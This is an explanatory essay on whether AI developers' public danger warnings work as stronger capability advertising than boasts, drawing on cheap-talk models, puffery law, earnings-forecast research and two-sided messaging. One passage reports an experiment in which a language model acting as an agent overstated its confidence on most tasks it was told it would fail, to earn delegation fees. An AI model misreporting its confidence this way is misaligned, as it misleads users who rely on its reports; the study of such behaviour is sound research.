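# Why a danger warning can be a more credible sign of an AI model's power than a boast

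## The argument that a warning advertises power

Companies that build large AI models often tell the public that those models could do serious harm. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it held back its text generator GPT-2, and Anthropic did so in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. A danger warning is a public statement of this kind by a developer about its own model. A boast, by contrast, is a direct claim that the model is excellent or ahead of everyone else's.

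People who are warned that a model can break into computer systems learn about a risk, but they also learn, or think they learn, how good the model is. Economists would call the warning a signal. A capability signal is any statement or act from which others infer how powerful a model is, whether or not anyone intended the inference. Both boasts and warnings can be capability signals, and a number of critics have argued that warnings are the better advertisement.

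### From outside critics to developers

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from a 2021 essay on technology criticism by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel was criticizing journalists, fringe writers and academics, not companies. In a passage quoted at length in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, he complained that these critics "invert boosters' messages" by keeping the promoter's picture of extraordinary change but replacing the benefits with risks. He called the result criti-hype, meaning criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic takes the technology's claimed power from the press release without testing it, and readers come away believing in that power more firmly than before.

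*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation in the United States, gives an example from the EU's AI Act. Early drafts of the act treated "emotion AI", software sold as a reader of people's feelings, mainly as a tool of mass emotional manipulation. That worry assumes the software works, which is the sellers' central claim. Advocates of a ban had to bring the discussion back to the harms these tools actually cause. In a better-known case, many people after 2016 blamed the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and its use of Facebook data, for Brexit and Donald Trump's election. The journalist Joseph Bernstein, whom Nirit Weiss-Blatt cites in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, pointed out that this alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, since advertisers would want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

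In 2023 commentators began to make a similar argument about AI developers' warnings. Brian Merchant was early to do so, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology, and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had said that at some point it would be quite easy to cause a great deal of harm with such models. Merchant asked why executives kept saying in public how much their own product worried them. He answered that frightening customers does no damage when the company is selling "fearsome power". He thought the warnings lead curious people to try the service and, more lucratively, lead managers who think the technology is about to sweep their industry to sign contracts so as not to fall behind. According to the historian David Noble, managers did the same during the factory automation of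 the 1970s and 1980s. Weiss-Blatt added that such talk might also attract future employees and investors.

Some writers also apply Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to developers' warnings about their own models. House of Ethics' *A Modern AI-Fable* uses it for a whole "disaster business" in the AI industry, and Vice, introducing an interview with Vinsel, remarked that people tell you a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. The extension is understandable, but Vinsel was describing critics who take their view of a technology from its promoters. A developer that warns about its own model has run the model, which outsiders often have not, and it also has something to sell. There is therefore more reason to listen to the developer than to an outside critic, and more reason to be suspicious.

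### The argument in five premises

Critics who call warnings good marketing seldom spell out why a warning should persuade anyone. The reasoning seems to need five premises:

1. Listeners discount boasts, because every developer has a motive to praise its own model.
2. A danger warning looks like a statement against interest, that is, a statement that appears to harm the person who makes it.
3. A danger warning seems to carry costs, such as lost customers or stricter regulation.
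4. A danger warning invites checking, since regulators, journalists and rivals will want to know whether it is true.
5. Danger implies capability: a model that can do great harm must be able to do a great deal.

Conclusion: a danger warning raises listeners' belief in a model's capability more than a boast does.

The claim about boasts is the least controversial. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes a technology world long used to large claims, such as Elon Musk's promise of a crewed mission to Mars within ten years, which he had been repeating for over a decade. Audiences can also compare praise for AI with their own use of it. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes the difficulty this creates for the companies. Many Americans who hear that today's AI will transform their lives look at their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about.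 Some readers discount even a third party's figures. *Against credulous AI hype*, for instance, treats one commentator's estimate of "hundreds of billions of dollars" in revenue as marketing to investors.

Merchant's question about the worried executives has force only if a warning appears to go against the speaker's interest. He allowed that such a warning comes with "a certain presumed credibility", but he thought the credibility undeserved because, in his view, the warning serves the seller very well. These positions are consistent, since the argument requires only that the warning appear to go against the seller's interest. Anyone Merchant convinces loses a reason to believe the warning, so it should work best as an advertisement among people who have never heard it described as marketing.

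There is similar reason to doubt that warnings are costly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists ways in which companies can benefit from talk of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Such talk can attract investment, give executives influence over policy, and let companies appear to ask for regulation while their less dramatic products escape it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a similar effect during negotiations over the AI Act, when attention to future catastrophe made discrimination and deepfakes look small. If these accounts are right, some warnings cost the companies that issue them nothing and may even benefit them. A warning that only seems costly could still persuade people, but it would not be good evidence of a model's power.

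How easily outsiders can check a warning depends largely on how specific it is. If a company reports that its model can find flaws in a particular kind of software, outsiders can in principle test the model on that software. If it says that AI may end civilization, they have much less to test. A commentary in Fortune (2024) complained that the major companies had converged on a story of imminent doom, but that none had offered a plausible, concrete scenario. Vague warnings like these are closer to boasts than the argument implies.

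The remaining step in the argument is from danger to capability. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, the linguist Emily Bender called doomerism another kind of AI hype, because saying that a system is so powerful it will kill us all is also a way of saying that it is very powerful. The media scholar Serazio (2026) made the same inference in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, joking that a technology that can wipe out civilization can surely deal with your email. The inference is loose, because many things are dangerous without being good at anything, and a model might be excellent at one harmful task and poor at the tasks that customers pay for.

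The argument needs two of the five premises. Listeners must discount boasts, or a warning would have little advantage over one, and danger must imply something about capability, or people could fully believe a warning without learning how powerful the model is. The other three premises are separate reasons to expect that a developer with an unimpressive model would hold back from warning about it, and one good reason might be enough.

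### A worked example

Suppose some developers are strong, meaning they have a model that is a large advance, and the rest are weak. Listeners cannot tell directly which are which, but they think 20% are strong. Suppose also that 90% of strong developers and 80% of weak ones boast, whereas 40% of strong developers and only 5% of weak ones issue a danger warning. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

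Suppose that 20 of 100 developers are strong and 80 are weak. If 18 of the strong ones and 64 of the weak ones boast, then 18 of the 82 who boast are strong, or 22%. A listener who hears a boast should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the developer is strong only from 20% to 22%. If eight strong developers and four weak ones warn, then eight of the twelve who warn are strong, so hearing a warning should raise the estimate to 67%.

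What drives the difference is the likelihood ratio: how much more often a strong developer than a weak one would send the message. For the boast it is 90/80, or 1.125. For the warning it is 40/5, or 8. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one works with odds:

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

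The odds that a developer is strong start at 1 to 4. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives 2 to 1, or the 67% from the count above. A message with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it carries no information about the developer's strength.

Warnings are persuasive in the example almost entirely because weak developers are assumed to give them seldom. The overall rarity of warnings has little to do with it, and it doesn't matter that most strong developers in the example never warn. If 4% of strong developers and 4% of weak ones warned, warnings would be very rare but useless as evidence. If 20% of weak developers warned instead of 5%, a warning would raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the developer is strong only to 33%. If about 36% of them warned, a warning would be no better than the boast as evidence, and at 40% it would not change the listener's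 estimate.

Warnings also affect how listeners judge developers who keep quiet. In the original example, 88 of the 100 developers issue no warning, and 12 of those are strong, so a listener who notices a developer's silence should lower their estimate of the chance that it is strong from 20% to about 14%. Silence therefore makes a strong developer look a little weaker than it is, which gives it a reason to warn that is unrelated to public safety.

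Listeners have to guess how often strong and weak developers issue warnings. Suppose they believe that 5% of weak developers warn when in fact 40% do. A warning will then raise their belief that the model is powerful from 20% to 67%, when it should have stayed at 20%. In this case the warning works as an advertisement and misleads nearly everyone who hears it. If the guess of 5% is correct, the warning is just as effective, but listeners are right to respond to it. So a critic who shows that warnings raise belief in a model's power has not yet shown that they deceive anyone.

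### True, sincere, effective

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw the posts in which he urged them not to underestimate the technology's power. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His posts were certainly a capability signal, though not a danger warning in the strict sense, because he no longer spoke for a developer.

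Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then backed him publicly and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing by a company weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

Both readings are about Anthropic's motives. We can't infer from either one whether the odds really are above 10%, or whether readers came away more impressed by Anthropic's models. Commentators often confuse these questions. A warning is true if it fits the facts about the model and the world, and sincere if the speaker believes it. It works as advertising if it makes the audience think the model is more powerful, which it can do whether or not it is true or sincere.

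*Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, which opposes the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), argues that chief executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. That seems right, since an executive who exaggerates for money may still be describing a real danger. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet points out in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that a community of people worried about advanced AI for decades, well before today's executives talked about it. The companies therefore did not make the danger up, though they may now find it useful.

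It is also a mistake to make the reverse inference and treat a false warning as proof of pretence. The 2024 commentary in Fortune held that doom was not close and described the companies as pretending that it was, but they could have been honestly wrong.

Merchant had a better argument about sincerity, based on conduct. In the Los Angeles Times column, he wrote that people who truly feared an ultra-powerful tool would not attach it to a search engine that billions can use. Altman replied that OpenAI should release the technology early, so that it could make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". Three years later, Axios found critics making much the same complaint about companies that warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. The critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Such conduct is some evidence of insincerity,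 but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Altman's position is at least coherent. New Lines Magazine, after noting how much publicity Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried gained from sounding the alarm, conceded that "they might actually believe it, too".

A warning can work as advertising even when the speaker is sincere. *Views on AI aren't binary* argues that academics and civil society groups can unintentionally promote corporate interests when they talk about existential risk. Advertising does need an audience, however. The political scientist Jascha Bareis told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, that "you cannot hype alone" and that even critics of a sensational claim help to stage it.

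Serazio applies this to Coxon. He writes that the risks can be real, as can the rewards of a trillion-dollar stock market listing, so a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". Coxon's denial therefore does not rebut Serazio, whose article gives no reason to think Coxon dishonest. The denial may even make the warning more effective as advertising, because a reader who had dismissed the warning as marketing, and who now believes Coxon, has lost the main reason for discounting what he wrote about the technology's power.

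## Why boasts are discounted

The argument starts from the claim that listeners discount boasts because every developer has a motive to praise its own model. American law treats sellers in general similarly, and economists have worked out fairly precisely how much listeners can learn from a biased speaker.

### Puffery in law

Lawyers use the word puffery for a seller's vague or exaggerated praise. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2014), in *Persuasive Puffery*, quote a 1957 definition by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. It covers "exaggerations reasonably to be expected of a seller" about how good a product is, when nobody can determine precisely whether they are true. In a later policy statement, the FTC (1983) said it generally does not pursue such claims if ordinary consumers do not take them seriously.

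Sellers cannot excuse every boast as puffery. One company tried to do so after advertising a television antenna as an "electronic miracle." The FTC rejected the defense because the company had surrounded the phrase with other gross exaggerations, and in that context the phrase would make buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than its rivals.

In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court recognized two forms of puffery: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on it, and a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion. A statement of fact has to be a "specific and measurable claim, capable of being proved false", and the slogan on its own did not meet that standard. The court cited an earlier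 ruling that a boast about "the most advanced home gaming system in the universe" did not meet it either. It also quoted a legal textbook that describes puffing as permission for sellers to lie as much as they like, provided they say "nothing specific".

But Papa John's went on to run advertisements saying that it made its sauce from fresh tomatoes and its dough with filtered water, while its largest rival used remanufactured tomato paste and tap water. The court held that these advertisements gave the word "better" a definite meaning and turned the slogan into a statement of fact. The statement was misleading, because the jury had enough evidence to conclude that the different methods had no measurable effect on the food. Papa John's still won the appeal, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the claim affected what people bought.

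By this standard, a developer that calls its model "the best in the world" is probably safe from a lawsuit, for the same reason that a careful listener learns little from the claim. But the legal rule concerns what buyers are entitled to rely on, which may differ from what they actually believe. In a survey by Papa John's, 48% of respondents thought the company had better ingredients than other national chains. The judges pointed out that nobody could tell whether those people had got the idea from the advertising or from eating the pizza.

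### Why a biased speaker can't be exact

Economists would call most puffery cheap talk, meaning a message that the speaker loses nothing by sending and that listeners cannot check. Two friends who want to meet at the same café can still rely on cheap talk to tell each other where they are going, because neither gains by lying. It becomes less reliable when the speaker wants the listener to believe something untrue.

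Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed how much information gets through in that situation. In their model a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. To apply this to AI, suppose that a model's quality is a number q between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows q. A customer doesn't, and has to form an estimate, e, from what the developer says. The customer wants the estimate to be right, whereas the developer wants it to be too high by an amount b, the bias. The customer knows how large the bias is. In the textbook version, each side's loss is the square of the distance from the estimate it would like:

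customer's loss = (e − q)²

developer's loss = (e − q − b)²

Suppose the bias is 5 points. If customers believed exact reports, a developer whose model rates 60 would report 65. Customers know about the bias, so they would learn to subtract 5, and the developer would then report 70. However much customers subtract, the developer has a reason to add another 5, so exact reports cannot keep a stable meaning.

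Coarser messages can, because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose that developers say only "fair", "good" or "excellent", and that everyone understands the words as follows:

| Message | Quality of the models it describes | Customer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Fair" | 0 to 13.3 | 6.7 |
| "Good" | 13.3 to 46.7 | 30 |
| "Excellent" | 46.7 to 100 | 73.3 |

A developer whose model rates 40 would like customers to think it rates 45, but no message has that effect. If it says "good", they estimate 30, which is 15 points too low. If it says "excellent", they estimate 73.3, which is about 28 points too high. It therefore says "good", which is true. The same reasoning applies to every other developer, so none of them gains by using the wrong word. Economists call such a stable pattern of behavior an equilibrium.

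The boundaries have to fall in particular places. A developer exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, so the estimate it wants must lie halfway between the two that customers would form. Each of those estimates is the midpoint of its range. If the lower range has width w and the upper one has width v, the halfway point lies (v − w)/4 above the boundary. The developer wants an estimate b above the boundary. Hence:

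v = w + 4b

With a bias of 5, each range must be 20 points wider than the one below it. "Excellent" then covers more than half of all models, while "fair" covers about an eighth. High praise is much less precise than faint praise only because customers know that developers tend to exaggerate.

The formula also limits how many messages there can be. Four ranges would need widths of w, w + 20, w + 40 and w + 60, which add up to more than 100, so a bias of 5 allows at most three. A larger bias allows fewer, and once it reaches 25 points, even two ranges are impossible. If there were one message for the very worst models and another for all the rest, customers would estimate about 0 after hearing the unfavorable message and about 50 after hearing the favorable one. A developer whose model rates 0, but who wants customers to think it rates more than 25, would prefer an estimate of 50 to one of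 0, so it would send the favorable message, as would every other developer. Customers would then keep the estimate of 50 they had before hearing any message.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium takes this form, in which the sender in effect reports only the range that contains the truth. With some further assumptions, they also showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' interests become more similar, provided the two use the finest available division into ranges. A sender who has not yet learned its private information would also prefer the finest division. Developers who do not yet know how good their next model will be would therefore gain, on average, if praise were more informative.

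### When everyone wants to look strong

An AI company's bias is probably larger than 5 points. A developer looking for customers or investors wants them to think its model is as good as possible, whatever the truth.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 developers are strong. Suppose that a customer will pay a developer $10 million multiplied by the probability that it is strong, and that at first only the strong developers say "we have the best model in the world". A customer who hears this is certain that the developer is strong and pays it $10 million, while developers who say nothing get nothing.

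That cannot last, since any weak developer can earn $10 million by making the same boast. Once all 80 of them do so, the customer hears it from 100 developers, of whom 20 are strong, and pays each of them $2 million. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the customer has learned nothing from the boasts. Each strong developer now earns $8 million less than before. The strong developers could try stronger language, but the weak ones could copy that too. They could also stop boasting, but a company that stays silent while all its rivals praise themselves risks looking weak.

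Pizza chains seem to have ended up making much the same boast. In a footnote to its ruling, the Fifth Circuit listed slogans from other chains, including "Best Pizza Ever," "Best Pizza on the Block" and "Best Pizza in Town: Honest!" The judges also quoted an earlier decision that any competitor should be free to make a claim as general as "The Best Beer in America." Customers can't use a claim that any competitor may make to tell the competitors apart.

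Reputation might restrain sellers from exaggerating, since they often want customers to come back. The FTC gives this as a reason to be cautious about bringing deception cases over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate. Some AI products are like that, since anyone can try a free chatbot and stop using it if it disappoints. Reputation probably restrains sellers less when the public cannot use a model yet, or when a business adopts it under a long contract.

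Reputation does not guarantee honest reports when a failure could be bad luck. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied a user who repeatedly decides whether to hand a task to an AI agent or do it herself. The agent first reports how confident it is, and it earns a fee whenever she hands over the task, even if the agent then fails. They proved that consistently honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium, because a user who took every report as honest would put a failure down to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

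They then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They estimated that these reports destroyed 68% of what the user and agent could have gained from delegation. About 71% of that loss came from information missing from the reports, which even the most sophisticated user could not recover. The experiment tested confidence in single tasks, so it doesn't show how often companies exaggerate in public. But it does illustrate a limit to discounting, because customers who ignore all boasts avoid being fooled by weak developers but still can't tell which developers are strong.

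### How buyers respond to unverifiable claims

In real markets, uncheckable claims do seem to affect sales, though not always in the way the seller wants. They would have no effect if buyers behaved exactly as in the example with 100 developers.

Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2019), in *Does cheap talk affect market outcomes?*, examined eBay listings from 2005 and 2006 in which sellers promised to give money to charity. Some sellers made donations that buyers could verify, while others made only unverifiable promises, which count as cheap talk. Listings with unverifiable promises were less likely to sell. This relationship was concentrated in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when charity listings of both kinds increased dramatically. Sellers who made unverifiable promises also had lower quality ratings than those who made verifiable donations. Elfenbein and colleagues conclude that buyers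 avoid cheap talk, and are right to, when more credible signals of quality are available.

However, listings with an unverifiable promise sold at higher prices when they did sell, which is harder to explain if buyers discounted the promises. Perhaps a minority of buyers believed the promise and paid extra for it. Sellers who made promises may also have set higher minimum prices, which would produce fewer sales and higher prices even if no buyer believed them. The study is only indirect evidence about boasts, because a promise to give to charity is not a claim about how good the product is.

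More direct evidence comes from Flippa, a website where people buy and sell online businesses. Washington State University's *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less* describes research by Chase Potter and Zhonghua Zhang on more than 2,100 listings for businesses sold there. Listings that made claims such as "fully automated" or "100% passive income" without evidence sold about 12% faster, but their average negotiated price was 66% lower.

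The two-thirds price gap doesn't show that boasting lowers the price of a business, because owners of poor businesses may boast more, having less else to say. Zhang suggests that buyers may also read puffery as a sign that the seller is in a hurry, which would explain both the faster sales and the lower prices. Either way, a boast in this market would be a bad sign. If weak sellers boast more often than strong ones, the likelihood ratio falls below 1, and a buyer who reads the boast should think less of the business. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the pattern, because sellers with several successful listings used more puffery than first-time sellers did.

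Companies keep paying for puffery, which is hard to explain if buyers see through it. A survey cited by Chakraborty and Harbaugh found puffery in 58% of a sample of 1,000 television advertisements. Their explanation is that praising one feature of a product tells buyers something about which feature is its strongest. In *Puffery as Occlusion*, Bao, Dukes and Xiao (2026) offer another explanation, in which puffery can work even if it contains no information. In their model, it affects purchases only when a buyer has limited attention and already leans towards the seller's product. The puffery then discourages her from learning things that would have changed her mind.

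A boast may help to sell a model even if listeners discount it as evidence of the model's power. This discounting therefore doesn't imply that developers waste their money on boasts, or that a warning must sell more than a boast whenever listeners find the warning more informative.

### Comparing like with like

A more serious objection is that many boasts are specific claims rather than puffery. Papa John's advertised that it had beaten Pizza Hut in a taste test, and it could show that 58% of tasters had preferred its traditional crust pizza, against 42% for Pizza Hut's. The jury found nothing deceptive in those advertisements. AI developers can similarly cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. A developer that reports its score on a public benchmark is boasting, but outsiders with access to the model can run the test themselves, so a weak developer that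 invented a high score would risk exposure. The argument about cheap talk therefore doesn't apply to such boasts, or applies much less.

Specific boasts can also mislead. The advertisements about sauce and dough were accurate in every detail, but they misled people because the details made no difference to the pizza. A benchmark score can likewise be accurate but have little to do with the work a customer needs done. Still, listeners have more reason to believe a benchmark score than a slogan.

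This matters because it is easy to compare a vague boast with a specific warning and then credit the warning's persuasiveness to its being a warning. Some invented examples make the problem clearer:

| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Boast | "This is the most intelligent model ever built." | "This model solved 90 of the 100 problems in a named public test." |
| Warning | "This model could be catastrophic in the wrong hands." | "This model broke into a named web browser without human help." |

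A specific warning is certainly more informative than a vague boast, but so is a specific boast. A fair test of whether warnings have an advantage compares warnings and boasts that are equally specific.

When a claim is specific, a boast and a warning can be almost the same. A company selling security software might happily print in a brochure that a model broke into a browser during a test. If listeners can check the result, they learn the same thing about the model's skill whether the developer sounds proud or worried. The warning would be more credible only if it seemed to harm the developer, or actually did harm it in ways the brochure would not.

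Like a vague boast, a vague warning that a model could be catastrophic in the wrong hands cannot be disproved, so it would fail the Fifth Circuit's test for a statement of fact, just as "Better Pizza" did. Publishing the warning may also hurt the developer no more than publishing the boast would, in which case it is cheap talk too.

If a warning costs nothing, weak developers will copy it. Suppose certainty that a developer is strong is worth $10 million. In the earlier example, a developer that warned would then receive about $6.7 million and one that stayed quiet about $1.4 million, so a weak developer could gain over $5 million by warning. Even after 20% of weak developers had done so, a warning would still be worth about $3.3 million and silence only $1.6 million. The incentive to copy lasts until weak developers warn as often as strong ones.

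Listeners may be slow to notice the commercial motive for frightening people about a product, since it is less familiar than the motive for praising it. But warnings are good evidence only if something keeps developers with weak models from issuing them.

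## Why an apparent admission is believed

A car dealer who says a car is reliable may be lying to sell it. A dealer who says its gearbox is failing seems to have no such motive, so most customers would believe the remark. The argument's second premise is that a danger warning looks like the remark about the gearbox.

The cheap-talk example with three messages has the same feature, since customers there could take faint praise more literally than high praise.

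US courts reason in a similar way. They usually exclude hearsay, but if a witness is unavailable, they may admit an earlier remark so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The Supreme Court has held that this exception does not cover the parts of a confession that did the speaker no harm. A danger warning often contains both kinds of statement too. A developer seems to damage itself by admitting that it cannot fully control its model, but its claim that the model is extremely powerful does it no obvious damage and would work as advertising.

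### Profit warnings

Much of the evidence on admissions in business comes from managers' forecasts of their own company's earnings. Researchers call a forecast good news if it is higher than stock analysts expected and bad news if it is lower.

Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003), in *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, compared how the stock market responded to good-news and bad-news forecasts. Investors always reacted to bad news. They reacted to good news only when managers added statements about the future that could later be verified, such as a revenue forecast. Looser commentary, which the researchers call "soft talk", was not enough. Managers offered soft talk about equally often with both kinds of forecast, but they were more likely to add verifiable statements to good news.

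The usual explanation is that people doubt claims the speaker has a motive to make. Miller (2009) reviewed the research in *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* and concluded that investors are skeptical of good news because managers often have reasons to give it, while bad news should be credible on its own. He cites a study of companies in financial distress, whose managers tend to forecast too optimistically. Analysts ignored good news from these companies but responded to bad news, sometimes too strongly.

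Investors who believe bad news may still be wrong to take it literally. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, compared 955 annual forecasts by 600 companies with the earnings those companies later reported. Good-news and bad-news forecasts were both too optimistic on average, by 1.5% and 1.8% of the share price respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rogers and Stocken then used facts about each company, such as its financial health, to predict how biased its forecast would be. Investors reacted less to good-news forecasts that were predicted to be more optimistic, so they were evidently discounting the optimism. They made no such adjustment for bad news. Over the next 30 trading days, however, share prices moved in the direction that the predicted bias implied, as if investors were gradually correcting a mistake.

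A sharp fall in the share price after a bad-news forecast doesn't necessarily mean that investors trust the manager. Kiplinger's *Bad News on Earnings?* describes research by Helen Hurwitz, who found bad-news forecasts less reliable than good-news ones. Bad news pushed share prices down by as much as 10%, while good news raised them by only 2%. Hurwitz thinks investors sell heavily because they suspect that things are even worse than the manager has admitted. But if investors had allowed for this at once, prices should not have kept adjusting in the following weeks, as Rogers and Stocken found they did.

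In both studies, bad-news forecasts typically erred by being too optimistic. Critics of AI companies suspect the opposite, that developers exaggerate the danger. Rogers and Stocken classed only 244 of the 955 forecasts as likely to be too pessimistic, and found no clear later correction for bad news of that kind. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether an audience can spot an exaggerated admission.

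Profit warnings also differ from danger warnings in a more basic way. People buy shares for future profits, so a manager who forecasts lower profits is telling investors they will get less of what they are paying for. A developer that calls its model dangerous is telling customers that it is less safe but perhaps more powerful, and many of them are paying for power.

### Two-sided messages

Marketing researchers call a message two-sided if it concedes a weakness while claiming a strength. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a 1987 study by Kamins and Marks, in which people believed puffery about one feature of a product when the advertisement conceded that another was weak. The common explanation is that buyers who hear something negative are less likely to think the seller is saying it to make a sale.

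Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, found that a concession can eventually make a product more attractive. They showed people in Israel an advertisement either with or without a warning about side effects. In one experiment, 71 smokers could order packs of a new cigarette brand, for delivery either within 24 hours or in three months. In another, 74 women could order an artificial sweetener either right after seeing the advertisement or two weeks later. In a third, 76 men rated a hair-loss drug, again either at once or two weeks later. The averages were as follows:

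| | Soon, no warning | Soon, warning | Later, no warning | Later, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette packs ordered | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener packages ordered | 5.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Appeal of the hair-loss drug (1 to 7) | 4.29 | 3.17 | 3.35 | 4.94 |
| Trust in the hair-loss advertisement (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 3.56 | 3.35 | 4.88 |

When there was little delay, the warnings put people off. After a delay, or when delivery was months away, the products sold better or appealed more with a warning than without one. Steinhart and colleagues argue that a warning worries people about the product but also makes the advertisement seem more trustworthy, and that distance in time weakens the worry and strengthens the trust. A follow-up study on memory fits this explanation. When 100 women tried to recall the sweetener advertisement, general recollections such as "I saw a warning"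 made up 21% of the total within minutes and 63% days later.

A fourth experiment is closer to a developer announcing a model but holding it back. All 34 participants saw an advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction drug that included a warning. Those who thought the launch was a year away rated the drug's attractiveness 4.67 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.74 among those who expected it soon. The group expecting a later launch was also more likely to agree that the warning made the advertisement trustworthy.

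These were small experiments, with fewer than 20 people in a typical group, and the size of the orders varied enormously. Several of the differences only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The warnings may not have looked like voluntary admissions, either. When the researchers tried in pilot studies to present a warning as the company's own choice, most participants did not believe it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about two-sided messages than about confessions. They suggest that a danger warning might do more for a developer's image after some months, once people remember that the company was frank but have forgotten the details. (Some people may also take side effects as a sign that a drug is strong, which is a separate explanation.)

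### Conceding control to claim power

A concession can also persuade buyers who don't trust the seller at all. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that claims that buyers can't check can be credible even when everyone knows the seller only wants a sale, as long as praising one feature means conceding another.

Their main example has a product with two features. For an AI model, these could be its power and how well people can control it. Suppose that every model rates 3 on one feature and 1 on the other, that either combination is equally likely, and that only the developer knows which one it has. Half of the customers give power three times as much weight as control, and the other half do the reverse. The price is 10:

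value to customer = (weight on power × power) + (weight on control × control) − price

Before the developer says anything, customers expect a rating of 2 on each feature, so the value is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 − 10 = −2 for both groups. Some will buy anyway for private reasons. A standard formula that allows for this gives the chance of a sale as e^v / (1 + e^v), where v is the value, which is 12% when v = −2.

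Now suppose the developer says that its model is powerful but hard to control. For customers who care mainly about power, the value is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 − 10 = 0, and the chance of a sale is 50%. For those who care mainly about control, the value is 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 − 10 = −4, and the chance is under 2%. The average chance is 26%, more than twice what it was before.

Customers can believe the developer because it would gain nothing by lying. If it said that the model was limited but easy to control, it would win over the other half of the customers instead, and its average chance of a sale would still be 26%. In a real market, more customers might care about power than about control, which would tempt every developer to claim that its model was powerful. Customers would then discount that claim until developers no longer gained by lying about power.

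The same concession can hurt a developer that was likely to make the sale anyway. If the price in the example is 6 instead of 10, the chance of a sale is 88% when the developer says nothing. If it says the model is powerful but hard to control, the chance rises to 98% in one group but falls to 50% in the other, so the average drops to 74%. The concession therefore suits a newcomer better than a market leader. In experiments that Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite, two-sided arguments likewise made people more willing to buy only if they were not already keen.

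A danger warning can make a model seem more powerful but less safe. It is therefore more likely to attract buyers who want power and can control the model themselves, such as a security team that will test it on an isolated network, than a hospital that wants software it can leave running unattended.

A developer may not need the hospital. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh discuss a defense lawyer who stresses that a client is innocent, even if he might be a scoundrel. If a conviction requires a unanimous jury, the lawyer has to win over only one group of jurors. A politician who needs the support of two groups with different concerns does better to say nothing informative. A developer that depends on a few large customers and investors resembles the lawyer, but one that also needs the consent of voters and legislators is more like the politician.

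Losing customers can even be profitable if the remaining ones pay more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a monopolist whose camera is excellent but hard to use, which puts some buyers off more than others. At the best price, its profit is:

profit = quality² / (4 × difficulty)

Suppose a warning makes customers think an AI model is 50% more powerful but twice as troublesome. The most profitable price then rises by 50%, the number of customers falls by a quarter, and profit rises by 12.5%.

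The model explains how a developer can raise belief in its AI's power by admitting that control is the AI's weaker feature. It gives less support to the claim that warnings are better than boasts. A rational customer who hears a developer praise only its AI's power will already infer that control is weaker, so the developer gains nothing by admitting it. The admission would matter mainly to customers who would not have drawn that inference, or if the developer would otherwise have boasted that the AI is both powerful and safe. Customers can believe a claim about both features only if it is moderate about each.

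Customers also learn only which of the two features is stronger. A developer with a mediocre model that is even worse on control could truthfully send the same message as one with a brilliant model. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that if the seller's gain is a weighted sum of what listeners believe about each feature, talk can reveal almost everything about a product except one dimension. With two features, listeners learn the balance between them but not the overall level. Customers therefore can't tell strong developers from weak ones by the trade-off alone.

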